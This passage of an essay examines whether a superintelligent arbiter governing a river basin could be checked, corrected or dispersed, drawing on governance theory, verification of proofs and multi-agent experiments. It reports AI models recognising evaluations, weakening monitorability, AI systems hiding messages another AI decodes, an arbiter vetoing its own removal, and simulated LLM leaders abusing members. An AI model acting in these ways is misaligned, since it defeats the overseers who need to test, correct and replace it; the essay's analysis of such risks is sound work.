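One compromise based on the models would have the superintelligence interpret the rules and the units enforce its rulings with their own police, engineers and courts. The arbiter would then have a strength of 0. If the city lost the case about the diversion, it would obey because its neighbours were ready to enforce the ruling, but they could decline to enforce a ruling they thought outrageous. This would restore some of the dispersed enforcement that Ostrom considered essential.

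The strongest units might then escape the law. If the city had a strength of 3 and the other four units had 1 each, all four would have to act against it. Any one of them could save the city by refusing to act, and the city could afford to pay it to refuse. This is a serious argument for giving the arbiter some force of its own, perhaps enough to decide a close contest but too little to overcome several units together.

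Units might also quietly fail to comply. Staton and Moore discuss the political scientist Georg Vanberg's argument that courts gain power when conflicts are transparent, because the public can then put pressure on politicians who defy them. A superintelligence could help without using force by publishing who had opened which gate and when, provided the units could check the readings.

The separation becomes doubtful if the units' own enforcement runs on the arbiter's system. Suppose the arbiter has no force of its own, but its system operates the gates, patrol vehicles and payments of three of the five equal units. If it can direct this equipment against the owners' wishes, it is stronger than the other two units combined and could coerce the basin, even though the constitution still assigns all enforcement to the units. If it controlled the equipment of only two units, the other three could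 still stop it.

A system that could switch the equipment off but not direct it would have a veto. It could not conquer anyone, but it could prevent enforcement against itself, which might be enough to keep it in office permanently. Ownership of the equipment matters less than whether the owners can operate it without the system. The units could test this by running the gates by hand for a week each year. They could also buy their systems from different suppliers, though this would help only if the systems did not collude.

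Advice is harder to separate than machinery. Suppose the units keep full control of their equipment, and three of them must act together to remove the arbiter. A unit that joins gains 2 if the attempt succeeds and loses 1 if it fails, while a unit that stays out gets nothing. If p is the chance of success, joining is worthwhile when

2p − (1 − p) > 0, or p > 1/3

All five units ask the same superintelligent adviser for p. If it answers 20 percent, they all stay out and the arbiter remains, but if it answers 60 percent, they all join and remove the arbiter. Either forecast would seem correct, because the units act on it. Even an adviser that tried to be honest would influence the result, and if the adviser is the arbiter, it decides whether anyone will challenge it.

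The institution in Hadfield and Weingast's model coordinates people in the same way when it announces that a seller has cheated. Relying on the arbiter's announcements is useful when it rules on the city's conduct, but dangerous when its own conduct is in question, because the units would be waiting for it to announce its own violation. They would need a signal that it does not control, such as a vote of their own courts, or a rule adopted in advance that they all stop enforcing its rulings if it closes an intake for more than a day. Any engineer could see whether an intake was shut, but a subtle misreading of the constitution would give the units no such signal unless somebody besides the arbiter could recognize the error.

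## Whether a far more capable arbiter can be checked

The units would have to judge the arbiter's work to recognize a subtle misreading of the constitution, and a superintelligent arbiter would be far better at that work than anyone judging it. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theories of government assume "cognitive comparability", meaning that rulers and the people they govern have roughly similar minds. Nobody had to state this assumption because it had always been true.

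Rost finds it in several theories that otherwise disagree. The philosopher John Rawls thought political power was legitimate only if citizens could follow and accept the reasons for it. Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, thought it was enough that obeying an authority helps people do what they already have reason to do. They can judge this from its record without following its reasoning, but they still have to be able to judge the record.

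### A bounded superintelligent authority

Rost tests the assumption on an imaginary institution that meets five conditions:

1. An AI system far more capable than any person or human institution, across many areas of government, holds a defined role among several levels of government.
2. A constitution limits it to a specified domain, such as resolving failures of coordination or checking that states comply with treaties.
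3. Lower governments keep full authority over everything they have not explicitly delegated.
4. Human institutions can constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve the role.
5. The arrangement needs periodic reauthorization.

This is close to the river basin's arbiter, with safeguards already written into the constitution. Rost's version is better in one respect, because the basin's arbiter would also interpret the meta-rules and so help decide which powers the units had delegated to it.

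Rost assumes a single system that is "minimally aligned", meaning that it at least tries to carry out its mandate. He thinks the question of how to govern the system is moot otherwise. The failures he describes can therefore occur without any malice on the system's part. They may not apply to every arrangement that uses AI, since he allows that several systems with different objectives might do better on some points.

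He then asks six questions of the institution, and tries each one first on an institution that people already have.

| Dimension | What it requires | Existing comparison | Why the AI authority fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | People can assess the reasons for its decisions | An algorithm that scores offenders for US judges | Existing theory has no answer |
| Accountability | It explains itself to a body that can penalize it | Central banks | Current technical limits |
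| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators | Current technical limits, though this is disputed |
| Non-domination | People can contest and direct what it does | The European Commission | Existing theory has no answer |
| Subsidiarity | It acts only where lower governments cannot | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Design that might be improved |
| Resilience | Government still works if it fails | Financial regulation after 2008 | Design that might be improved |

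Rost calls the failures in accountability and corrigibility contingent, because better technology might fix them. He calls the other four structural, because they would persist however engineers built the system. Better institutions might fix two of these, for example by letting an independent body enforce the limits of the mandate. The remaining two are failures of legitimacy and non-domination. For these, he thinks political theorists would first have to work out what justification and control could mean between such unequal parties.

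Rost considers a proposal inadequate if it fails on any one dimension. That standard is very demanding, and he concedes that existing institutions do not fully meet it either. A city choosing between the arbiter and a slow, partisan human court would want to know which one fails worse, and it cannot learn that from a list of necessary conditions.

### Checks that fail together

Rost's most important claim is about how the safeguards depend on one another. He follows the political scientist Mark Bovens in dividing accountability into three parts: an institution has to be open about what it does, justify itself to a suitable body, and face consequences if it performs badly. One of these checks can be weak while the others work. A central bank, for example, may be secretive about its reasoning but still have to answer questions from legislators, who have economists to help them. If its answers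 are poor, politicians can appoint someone else to run it.

Rost argues that all three checks weaken when the arbiter is a superintelligence. Published reasoning and testimony are both of little use to people who cannot follow the reasoning. Overseers can still threaten a penalty, but they need to know when to impose it, and the system may be able to avoid it. He thinks legitimacy and non-domination weaken for the same reason, since people must be able to judge an authority before they can accept its reasons or contest its decisions.

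Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose three bodies review the arbiter's rulings, and each misses one wrongful ruling in five. If they miss different ones at random, all three miss the same ruling only once in 125 times (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Now suppose that a share s of wrongful rulings is too subtle for any human reviewer. With k reviewers, each missing a share m of the rest, the share that escapes everybody is:

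s + (1 − s) × mᵏ

If s is 10 percent, about 10.7 percent of wrongful rulings escape three reviewers, and just over 10 percent escape ten. Adding reviewers helps only with the errors that people can recognize.

The claim is narrower than it may sound, since Rost says that corrigibility, subsidiarity and resilience fail for separate reasons. A penalty also doesn't always require an accurate judgment of performance. A five-year term, for example, ends whether or not anyone understood the arbiter's rulings.

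Rost also separates opacity from incomprehensibility. Reasoning is opaque if people lack access to it or the tools to interpret it. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that estimates whether offenders will commit further crimes, provided they received warnings about its limitations. COMPAS is a simple statistical model, but it was opaque because its developer claimed its workings as a trade secret, so disclosure would have removed the opacity. Better tools for examining AI systems might similarly remove some of a superintelligence's opacity.

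People couldn't follow incomprehensible reasoning even if they had full access to every step. A diligent reader can work through a judge's difficult 200-page opinion. Rost expects a superintelligence to be different, because he thinks its advantage would come from mental operations that humans can't perform, and that it would lose this advantage if it had to reason in human terms. He admits that if the problem is only opacity, the failure of legitimacy becomes a technical one.

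His expectation seems too strong. Some of the arbiter's advantage could come from speed and volume. It might take a million steps, each of which a hydrologist could follow, but which together would take more than a lifetime to check. People could then divide the work, check a sample of the steps, or use a machine to check them.

### How a limited mandate grows

The constitution in Rost's example confines the system to a specified domain. He describes three routes by which the mandate would grow anyway.

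The arbiter could gain power through voluntary delegation. Suppose a city council makes twenty kinds of decision, and each year it hands one of them to the arbiter because the arbiter would do it better. After fifteen years the council has five left. Every transfer was lawful and democratic, and each may have been sensible on its own. The arbiter now holds the same powers as if it had seized them, but nobody had an occasion to resist.

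A crisis could expand the mandate faster. If a dam were about to fail and the arbiter saved a town downstream by opening gates it had no authority over, the units' assembly could hardly condemn it. Rost points out that the same ability that lets the arbiter succeed also makes later approval likely, and the next unauthorized act then has a precedent.

The third route is through blurred boundaries. River levels affect harvests, harvests affect tax revenue, and tax revenue pays for schools. If an arbiter could trace such connections better than anyone else, it could show that almost any local decision affected the river. Rost thinks the arbiter would have an incentive to widen its role in the name of coordination.

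Each route needs a different remedy. A rigid constitution can slow voluntary delegation. The units can write rules for crises in advance, for instance that any emergency act outside the mandate lapses after thirty days. For blurred boundaries, Rost proposes that an independent body decide where the mandate ends. This remedy is unavailable under the proposal for a superintelligent arbiter, because the arbiter itself decides where everyone's powers end, including its own.

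A right to object may not help much. National parliaments in the EU have eight weeks to argue that a draft law interferes in matters better left to the member states. If objections reach a third of the parliaments' votes, the European Commission must review the draft but may decide to keep it. In 2012 twelve parliaments objected to a proposal on the right to take collective action, such as strikes. The Commission never accepted their objection, and explained that it withdrew the proposal because governments did not support it. Rost concludes that the parliaments succeeded only because the politics already favoured withdrawal.

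A rule that lower governments keep whatever they can do well protects them less as the arbiter improves. Rost thinks the better defence is that communities may value governing themselves even when somebody else would govern them better. The religious community could make this argument about its site however good the arbiter became, but somebody would still have to enforce that limit on the arbiter's authority.

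### Gradual disempowerment

Rost imagines one system that holds an office. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control without such an office, and without any AI system seeking power. They argue that institutions serve people because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because institutions depend on people's work and cooperation. A government needs taxpayers, and its police and soldiers can refuse an order.

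As AI takes over the work, this dependence shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states funded by oil revenue, whose governments need less tax from their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Elections might continue while politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass and what existing laws mean. The law might become so complex that citizens could not use it without an AI system's help.

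In the basin, a vote on whether to keep the arbiter is a deliberate form of control. The arbiter's need for engineers at the gates also gives people control over it, though not by design, and that control disappears when somebody automates the gates. Automating them requires no constitutional amendment, and the vote may go ahead on schedule for years before anybody notices that those voting to remove the arbiter could not have done much even if they had won.

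Both accounts predict that safeguards will fail together, but for different reasons. Rost thinks they all rely on the overseers' ability to judge. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions use their power to influence each other, so a company that grows rich by replacing workers can use the money to weaken the laws meant to restrain it. This problem would remain even if Rost's were solved. A city whose lawyers understood every ruling perfectly would still be weak if nobody in the basin needed its people.

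The comparison with oil states gives some reason to expect this effect, but little indication of how large or fast it would be. A critique of such scenarios, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), observes that they combine people's gradual loss of influence with uninterrupted technological progress. This is a substantial assumption, because a long breakdown or a political backlash could give the units a chance to take work back if they still had people who knew how to do it.

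### Whether Rost's verdict was inevitable

Rost considers the objection that he has rigged the test. He takes his dimensions from democratic and republican theory, which requires that people be able to understand and contest the power over them. He applies them to something defined as beyond human understanding, so a negative result looks guaranteed.

He replies that the same framework gives mixed results for existing institutions. Central banks, for example, largely pass the test of accountability, while the sentencing algorithm partly fails the test of legitimacy. He adds that someone who relies only on the intuition that superintelligent government would be bad cannot identify which of its failures better engineering might fix.

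The second reply is more convincing than the first. Mixed results for human institutions show that the framework can distinguish between them, but people can understand all of those institutions at least roughly, so the results do not show that any superintelligent authority could pass. On legitimacy and non-domination, the verdict follows fairly directly from the definitions, but it is uncertain whether the definitions describe a real arbiter. That depends on whether less capable people can ever check more capable systems.

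### Checking what nobody could have found

The units can often check a far more capable arbiter, because checking an answer may be much easier than finding it. Suppose the arbiter announces that no schedule of gate openings can meet everyone's needs. The units might search through millions of schedules without being sure that it was right. But the arbiter can point out that the river supplies 100 million litres a day, that the city needs at least 40 million, the farms 35 million and the protected site 30 million, and that none of them can reuse another's water. Anyone can add up the three needs and see that the total, 105 million, is more than the river supplies.

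Mathematics supplied a far larger example in 2026. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He made it with the company's Claude model. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its shared library of mathematics, certified that the proof was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

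According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), the people checking the proof relied on four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published shortly before. The questions were whether the hypothesis as written in Lean means what mathematicians mean by it, whether the library builds without errors, whether its final theorem is that hypothesis, and whether the proof exploits a bug in Lean. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two independent tools compared the theorem with the official statement of the hypothesis, and several checking programs, some written by outsiders and in other programming languages, examined the proof.

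So people who could not have found the proof, and have not read it, have excellent reasons to believe it. Rost's picture of overseers who lose every check at once does not fit this case, because the checkers only had to run programs that Claude did not control. They did not have to judge Claude's reasoning or trust its intentions.

Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that mathematicians are struggling to understand the proof. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a real proof has to be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. This is much like Rawls's demand that citizens be able to follow the reasons for a decision. A mathematician can go years without understanding a proof while others study it, but a religious community that has just lost its site might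 reasonably want more than a certificate that the ruling contains no errors.

### A ruling that a machine could check

A ruling on jurisdiction combines a rule, some facts and a chain of reasoning from them to a result. Take the earlier example of a precise rule for diversions, with its limits of 5 percent and 14 days. In a form that a computer could check, it reads:

the city may divert if and only if r < 0.20 and q ≤ 0.05 and t ≤ 14

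Here r is how full the reservoirs are, q is the share of the river that the city would take, and t is the number of days. If r is 0.17, q is 0.04 and t is 10, the city wins, and the basin authority's engineers can confirm it on their own computers. The method would also work for much longer reasoning, such as checking whether a ruling is consistent with thousands of coded precedents. It could settle some questions about the arbiter's own position, like whether enough units had voted to dismiss it.

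The city and the basin authority read the clause "able to handle it" differently. The arbiter can produce a valid proof that the city decides if it uses the city's reading, or that the city does not if it uses the basin authority's. A checking program would accept both proofs, because it only looks for faulty steps and doesn't test which definition is right.

The Riemann proof avoided this problem. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) explains that the shared library already contained an official, expert-approved statement of the hypothesis, so Alpöge could not word it to suit his proof. The units could likewise agree on formal definitions before any dispute arose. They would then have independent access to the rule, as Hart's cricket players did, but only for the terms on which they could agree.

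The facts are harder to check than the logic. Meters can record how full a reservoir is, but a ruling may depend on a forecast, such as one that a diversion would damage the site. The units can compare forecasts with what happened later, but they need many cases to judge the arbiter's accuracy. An arbiter that claims to be right 90 percent of the time but is right only 80 percent of the time has a 38 percent chance of getting at least nine out of ten forecasts right. And if the arbiter forbids a diversion, the units can't observe whether it would have damaged the site.

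Machine checking could therefore catch most errors of logic and procedure, far more than one would expect from Rost's argument. He would probably accept part of this, since he suggests limiting such a system to areas where people can assess the outcomes. But disputes that reach the arbiter will often depend on a forecast or the meaning of a vague term, and in those cases the units would still have to rely on its judgment.

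### An arbiter that suspects a test

If several readings of a clause are defensible, bias will show up only as a pattern across many rulings. The units could look for such a pattern by giving the arbiter pairs of invented disputes with the same facts but with the city and the basin authority swapped. A neutral arbiter should change its ruling only if the swap matters legally.

Testing the arbiter with invented disputes works only if it treats them like real ones. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, in 96 percent of runs the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*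 (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers anticipated.

A model may suspect that it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. The forum writer cheema (2026) draws this distinction in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and looks for evidence in Anthropic's own audits. In 43 percent of the audit transcripts, Anthropic's tools linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. For three other recent Claude models, the figure was between 32 and 36 percent. But Anthropic said little about how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

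Tests can mislead the units if the arbiter can tell them from real cases. A biased arbiter might rule fairly whenever it suspects a test. If it suspects one in 96 percent of both tests and real cases, it shows bias in 4 percent of each, and the tests are accurate. If its suspicion falls to half of real cases but stays the same in tests, the tests still find bias 4 percent of the time, while the arbiter shows bias in 50 percent of real cases. An arbiter that could never rule out a test would be fairly safe, but one that knew every council and canal in the basin would probably recognize an invented dispute at once.

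The units would do better to examine real rulings afterwards, since the arbiter had to consider their consequences. But with only a few dozen disputes a year, no two quite alike, a modest bias could take many years to detect.

### Override and renewal

If the units cannot reliably judge the arbiter, they need ways to limit it that do not depend on judging it well. Rost requires that people be able to use an override with the abilities they have. A rule that two-thirds of the units may suspend the arbiter for any reason meets this requirement, but a rule that they must first prove an error does not. Voters similarly remove governments, often without understanding economic policy. But under the two-thirds rule, the units will sometimes suspend a good arbiter because they dislike a correct ruling.

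Rost's historical model is the Roman dictator, whom the Senate could appoint in an emergency for at most six months to preserve the constitution, not to change it. In 458 BC Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost thinks such limits held because the dictator's advantage over others was modest, he belonged to a community that expected him to step down, and he would have suffered for refusing. The limits had failed by 44 BC, when Julius Caesar became dictator for life. A superintelligence would have a much larger advantage and might not care about its standing in any society.

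Under periodic renewal, the arbiter's authority ends unless enough units vote to extend it, so they do not need to organize a revolt to remove it. But they can vote freely only to the extent that they could bear to lose the arbiter. Suppose the arbiter's advantage over its best replacement is worth 2, and that replacing it would mean a further loss of 1 in the first year, plus 1 for each additional year that the units let their own experts go. After one year, they would dismiss it for any abuse that did them more than 3 in harm. After ten years, the abuse would have to do more than 12 in harm, so the same renewal clause would limit the arbiter much less.

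The units can keep that cost down by paying for hydrologists and lawyers they seldom need, though they will be tempted to stop each time they set a budget. They also need evidence from sources other than the arbiter when they vote on renewal, or the vote will mainly measure how persuasive the arbiter is.

An override also needs somebody who can carry it out. If the arbiter still runs the gates after its authority lapses, the units have no water, even though they have won legally.

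### An arbiter that accepts correction

The arbiter might stand down when the units told it to. AI safety researchers call a system corrigible if it cooperates when people correct it or shut it down. Rost sees three ways a superintelligence might be corrigible. It might value accepting correction, its design might make resistance impossible, or it might lack the ability to resist. He thinks the first restates the problem of aligning AI with human values, nobody has demonstrated the second in a system that capable, and the third contradicts the assumption of superintelligence.

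He leaves open a fourth possibility, that the system might conclude it should accept correction because good government depends on people's trust. An arbiter that wanted its rulings to work would have reason to keep the units' trust. But an arbiter that accepted correction for this reason might stop if it came to believe that resisting would serve the units better in a particular drought.

To be corrigible in any useful sense, the arbiter would also have to let some other body decide disputes about whether its dismissal was lawful, even when it was sure that body was wrong.

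If the arbiter did all this, the units could replace it whenever they liked, so by the definition it would seem not to be an apex. But they could replace it only because it let them. On Pettit's view of domination, it would therefore still be their master, even if it were exceptionally considerate.

A single arbiter that controlled the gates could seize power without persuading anyone, whereas an army can act only if thousands of people obey. Kulveit and colleagues stress that people in the security forces can question or refuse orders. A general who wants to seize power therefore has to persuade many others, any of whom may decline or report the plan. This difference counts against a defender of the arbiter, who could reply that every democracy is in the same position because its army could overthrow the government and chooses not to.

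A better test is whether the units could still check the arbiter if it stopped being willing to be checked. If they could cut its power, work the gates by hand and install a successor, its willingness is convenient but their control does not depend on it. Otherwise, the arbiter is an apex that currently chooses not to act like one. The same test applies when the arbiter's makers have built the willingness into it. The units keep control if engineers who answer to them can inspect that part of the design and repair it against the arbiter's wishes. If only the arbiter can tell whether it is still willing, the units have to rely on its word.

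A superintelligent arbiter that promised to step aside when asked might keep its promise. If it reliably did so, it would be a far better ruler than most that people have had, and the units might reasonably prefer it to a weaker court that served them badly. But they would still be choosing a single ruler over the whole order, and much of their evidence that it was benevolent would come from tests it may have recognized as tests.

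## Whether exit and several arbiters keep authority dispersed

Units that cannot judge an arbiter well might still be able to leave it. They could license several superintelligences instead of appointing one for the whole river basin, and let each unit choose which one hears its cases. A city that felt badly treated would move to another arbiter when its contract ended, without having to prove an error or persuade two-thirds of the other units to act.

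Economists and philosophers have argued since the 1970s about a similar proposal for human beings, in which private agencies sell protection and judgment. They disagree mainly about whether the agencies would stay separate.

### Agencies that must agree with their rivals

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined people without a government who hire protection agencies. Eventually, clients of two agencies quarrel and the agencies disagree about who is right. If they fight and one usually wins, the loser's clients move to the winner. If each wins near its own base, they end up with separate territories. If they are evenly matched, they tire of fighting and agree to send such cases to a third judge. Nozick thought all three paths would leave almost everyone in an area under one system of judgment. In the third, which is the closest to a basin with several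 arbiters, the agencies keep their names and clients but share a court of appeal.

Nozick also thought that a dominant agency could forbid rivals to use risky methods against its clients, as Powell and Stringham (2009) explain in *Public choice and the economic analysis of anarchy*. It would owe the rivals' clients compensation, which it could provide as protection. The agency would then be a minimal state, although nobody had set out to create one.

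The economist Tyler Cowen argued in 1992 that cooperation would lead to the same result. An agency is of little use to its clients if other agencies ignore its decisions, so agencies need a network whose members respect each other's rulings and punish outlaws. But the network could use the same punishments against newcomers and members who refuse to collude. Caplan's *Outline of a Critique of Tyler Cowen's "Law as a Public Good"* (1993) quotes Cowen's central claim: "If punishing potential competitors is too costly, punishing outlaws is too costly."

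On this view, having many agencies would not do much to keep authority dispersed. Cowen points out in *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy* that many police forces and local governments exist today and still act together. He thinks the number of sources of final arbitration matters instead. Ten arbiters that sent their disagreements to one appeal body would count as one source.

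David Friedman, the economist Cowen was answering, denied that the agencies need a network. His chapter *Anarchy and Efficient Law* (1996) describes a system in which each pair of agencies agrees in advance on an arbitrator for disputes between their clients. Twenty agencies would need up to 190 agreements, and no single body would oversee them all. A group with unusual needs, such as a sect that forbids oaths, could have its agency negotiate special terms. The religious community in the basin might do well under this system.

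Friedman admits that two agencies have no reason to consider how their rules affect other agencies' clients. This matters little in a dispute over a broken contract but a great deal in one over a river. The city's arbiter and the basin authority's arbiter could agree on a drought rule that suited both but ruined a farming district that used a third arbiter. Friedman also accepts that if two agencies cannot agree on an arbitrator, they settle the dispute by force, so the first set of rules reflects what each side could threaten.

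### Whether cooperation leads to collusion

Caplan's reply to Cowen distinguishes two kinds of boycott. An agency that refuses to deal with thieves protects itself, so it needs no pressure to join in. An agency that refuses to deal with a price-cutter gives up a profitable trade for the benefit of its competitors, and will be tempted to cheat. *Networks, Law, and the Paradox of Cooperation* (Caplan and Stringham 2003) calls the first kind of interaction self-enforcing and the second non-self-enforcing. It gives the example of nineteenth-century American clearinghouses, which member banks used to monitor each other's solvency. The clearinghouses did not enable the banks to fix interest rates.

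Cowen and Sutter (2005), in *Conflict, Cooperation and Competition in Anarchy*, accept that fixing prices takes more organization than settling disputes, but they think settling disputes already takes a lot. A network has to decide who belongs, who may arbitrate, which rules apply and when to expel a member. Once it can make these decisions, it can also tell its members not to arbitrate with a new agency. The new agency's clients would then have to fight or give way in every dispute. Each member has its own reason to stand firm, because an agency that gives way may lose clients to one that does not.

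The network could also make its own members change their laws. If two-thirds of the members can expel one, they can threaten an agency whose rules they dislike. Cowen and Sutter give the example of an agency that lets its clients use drugs. In the basin, eight of the twelve arbiters could refuse to recognize the religious community's arbiter until it stopped protecting sacred sites.

Cowen and Sutter also cite the National Collegiate Athletic Association, which American colleges founded in the early 1900s to make football less violent. The colleges later used it to limit what they paid their athletes, and a rival association did not stop them.

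Caplan suggests that a network is strong enough to collude when its members deal with each other constantly, depend on shared services and have little other business. He thought private police would form a weak network, because most crime is local and police also patrol streets and guard buildings. Arbiters on one river look much stronger by his tests, because they would meet in case after case, rely on the same gates and measurements, and do nothing except arbitrate. Cowen's argument therefore seems more convincing for them than for the agencies he had in mind.

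Superintelligence may strengthen the worry that arbiters will collude, since Caplan and Stringham's counterargument relies on cartel members cheating one another. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter by Christine Peterson, Mark Miller and Allison Duettmann, describes research on AI agents that can read each other's source code. Such agents might prove in advance how the others will act, and so cooperate where we would normally expect cheating. The chapter also describes an experiment in which an AI system concealed insider information about a company in a remark about the weather. People could not make sense of the remark, but another AI system decoded it. Arbiters with both abilities could collude secretly and trust each other to keep the agreement.

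One remedy is a regulator that breaks up cartels. Hanson (2000), in *Law as a Regulated Private Good*, proposes private law under a central government that only defends the country and prevents collusion between providers of law. He expects public opinion to keep the government to those two tasks. This might work, but a body strong enough to break up any group of superintelligent arbiters could itself become the ruler.

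Medieval Iceland is probably the closest historical case to choosing an arbiter. Chieftains set up courts and judged cases, and Icelanders could change chieftains without moving. Powell and Stringham report that these institutions lasted more than 300 years. But the chieftains shared one national assembly and one body of law. By the thirteenth century, a few families had collected most of the chieftaincies and were fighting each other, and in the early 1260s the Icelanders accepted the king of Norway as their ruler. The freedom to leave a chieftain had not prevented power from slowly concentrating, although the system lasted longer than many governments do.

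### When the threat of leaving deters abuse

In *The Delegation Dilemma*, Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (October 2026) calculated how large a group can grow before its leader stops caring whether anyone leaves. The leader, called a centre, makes decisions for a group of m members, including itself. The members split a fixed cost κ equally in every round. Every member except the centre also bears a private cost ℓ for giving up control.

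Membership is binding for L rounds. During that time the centre can abuse a member by taking an amount d from it each round. When the L rounds end, the abused member leaves with probability α, and nobody takes its place. After each round, the game continues with probability δ.

People have a reason to join if sharing the cost saves them at least as much as they lose by giving up control:

κ − κ/m ≥ ℓ

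The centre has a reason to behave well if losing a member would cost it at least as much as abuse would bring in:

αδᴸ × κ / [m(m − 1)] ≥ d(1 − δᴸ)

When one member leaves, each remaining member's share rises by κ / [m(m − 1)]. This increase shrinks quickly as the group grows, so a large group attracts members, but its centre has less reason to treat any one of them well.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues set κ at 1, ℓ at 0.6, d at 0.4, δ at 0.99 and L at 5. With these values, the centre gains about 1.96 from abusing one member for five rounds, allowing for the chance that the game ends early.

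| Group size | A member's cost per round (1 if alone) | Centre's expected loss if abused members always leave | Centre's expected loss if they leave 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.10 | 47.5 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 15.8 | 1.6 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 0.73 | 1.7 | 0.2 |

A group of two is not worth joining, because a member would pay less alone. In a group of eight, abusing a member is profitable even though the victim is certain to leave. Groups of three to seven are both worth joining and accountable. With these numbers, thirty people who all wanted to belong to such a group would need at least five centres, so accountable delegation has to be polycentric.

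The result depends heavily on how often members leave after abuse. If they leave only 10 percent of the time, the upper limit on group size falls to two, and no size works because people join only groups of three or more. Even a group of three works only if members leave at least about one time in eight.

The rate is the chance that a unit notices the abuse multiplied by the chance that it then leaves. A unit that noticed one in five subtle misreadings of the constitution, and left half the time when it did, would have a rate of exactly 10 percent. Units therefore still need to judge their arbiters, even when they are free to choose among them. That freedom lets a unit act alone on its judgment, but a unit that never notices the abuse has no reason to leave.

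Longer commitments also weaken the threat. The upper limit on size falls from seven to five if membership lasts 10 rounds instead of 5, and to three if it lasts 20. Beyond 34 rounds, no size works. But commitments cannot be too short, because a city that could leave on hearing an unwelcome ruling would not be bound by it.

Exit might also be a weaker deterrent if the arbiter is an AI system. Exit deters a centre because the centre needs members to share a cost. If κ is 0.75 instead of 1, only groups of five or six work, and if κ is 0.5 nobody gains from joining. A superintelligence that was cheap to run might lose little when a client left. The units could increase that loss, for example by paying arbiters well for each unit they served. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues add that audits, reputation or several members leaving together could keep larger groups accountable.

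### Thirty agents and their centres

The researchers then ran ten simulations, each with 30 agents controlled by the language model GPT-6 Luna. In five simulations, one agent began as the centre of a group of all 30. In the other five, every agent began alone and could volunteer to lead. Each simulation had 20 periods of five rounds, and abused members always left at the end of a period.

The researchers called a period polycentric if it had at least two groups of three to seven members at the same time. Of the 200 periods, 117 were polycentric, 55 after a centralized start and 62 after a decentralized one. No arrangement lasted. Groups grew to as many as 14 members, their centres abused them, members left, and new groups formed.

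Most of the benefit went to the centres. Sharing costs left the agents better off in total, but after a centralized start the centres took 104.4 percent of the gain, so the other members were collectively worse off than if they had stayed alone. After a decentralized start the centres took 91.9 percent. Having several centres therefore did little by itself to protect the other members. One reason is that departures were often temporary. Former members could regain the option of returning, and other agents could join, so a centre could expect to replace the members it drove away.

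The researchers also gave the decisions Luna had faced to GPT-6 Sol, a more capable model. Luna volunteered to lead 96.5 percent of the time and Sol 99.2 percent, but they differed more in how they used the position. In 1,988 identical situations, Sol began new abuse in 41.8 percent and Luna in 31.8 percent. Where only Sol chose abuse, Luna's explanations mostly concerned the higher costs that would follow when members left, while Sol's mostly concerned the likelihood of replacing them. These explanations may not be what caused the decisions, but they suggest that a more capable centre might be harder to deter if it sees more clearly that it can withstand losing members.

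The instructions told every agent to maximize its own total payoff and described abuse neutrally as "alternative treatment", so these results do not forecast how an aligned arbiter would behave. An arbiter that sincerely tried to carry out its mandate would gain nothing from taking a unit's water. With d at zero, the centre's condition holds for a group of any size, and one arbiter for all thirty would be as accountable as five.

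The model therefore supports having several arbiters only if the units doubt the arbiters' motives. A separate argument for having several, even if they all mean well, is that an honest mistake by one would affect fewer units, and those units could leave once they recognized it.

### Copies of one model

That argument fails if the arbiters make the same mistakes. If the city leaves its arbiter over a bad reading of "able to handle it", and the new arbiter runs on a copy of the same model, the city will probably get the same reading.

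Mukhopadhyay and colleagues distinguish structural polycentricity, where authority is spread over several centres, from behavioural diversity, where the centres act differently in similar situations. They cite research showing that even different language models tend to give similar answers to open-ended questions. In their experiment, Sol and Luna agreed on whether to begin abuse in 65.7 percent of identical situations. If each had begun abuse at random, at its usual rate, they would have agreed about 53 percent of the time. The researchers did not test whether two centres run by the same model make correlated decisions.

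Correlated errors can remove much of the benefit of having several arbiters. If three arbiters each misread a clause 10 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8 percent of the time. If they are copies that always agree, the majority is wrong 10 percent of the time, and their unanimity makes the ruling look more reliable than it is.

Arbiters that disagree with one another do not necessarily hold separate power. If one company trains and updates all of them, it could change every arbiter in the basin in an afternoon, which would make it a good candidate for the hidden apex. Two copies of one model would be separate powers if each had a different owner who could retrain or stop it, but they would have the same blind spots. To get the full benefit of several arbiters, the units would need different models under different control.

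### Disputes between arbiters

If the arbiters really are separate, the city's arbiter might permit the diversion in the drought while the basin authority's arbiter forbids it. A permanent judge over both would restore the single arbiter, as Nozick's third path suggests, so the units would need some other way to settle the dispute.

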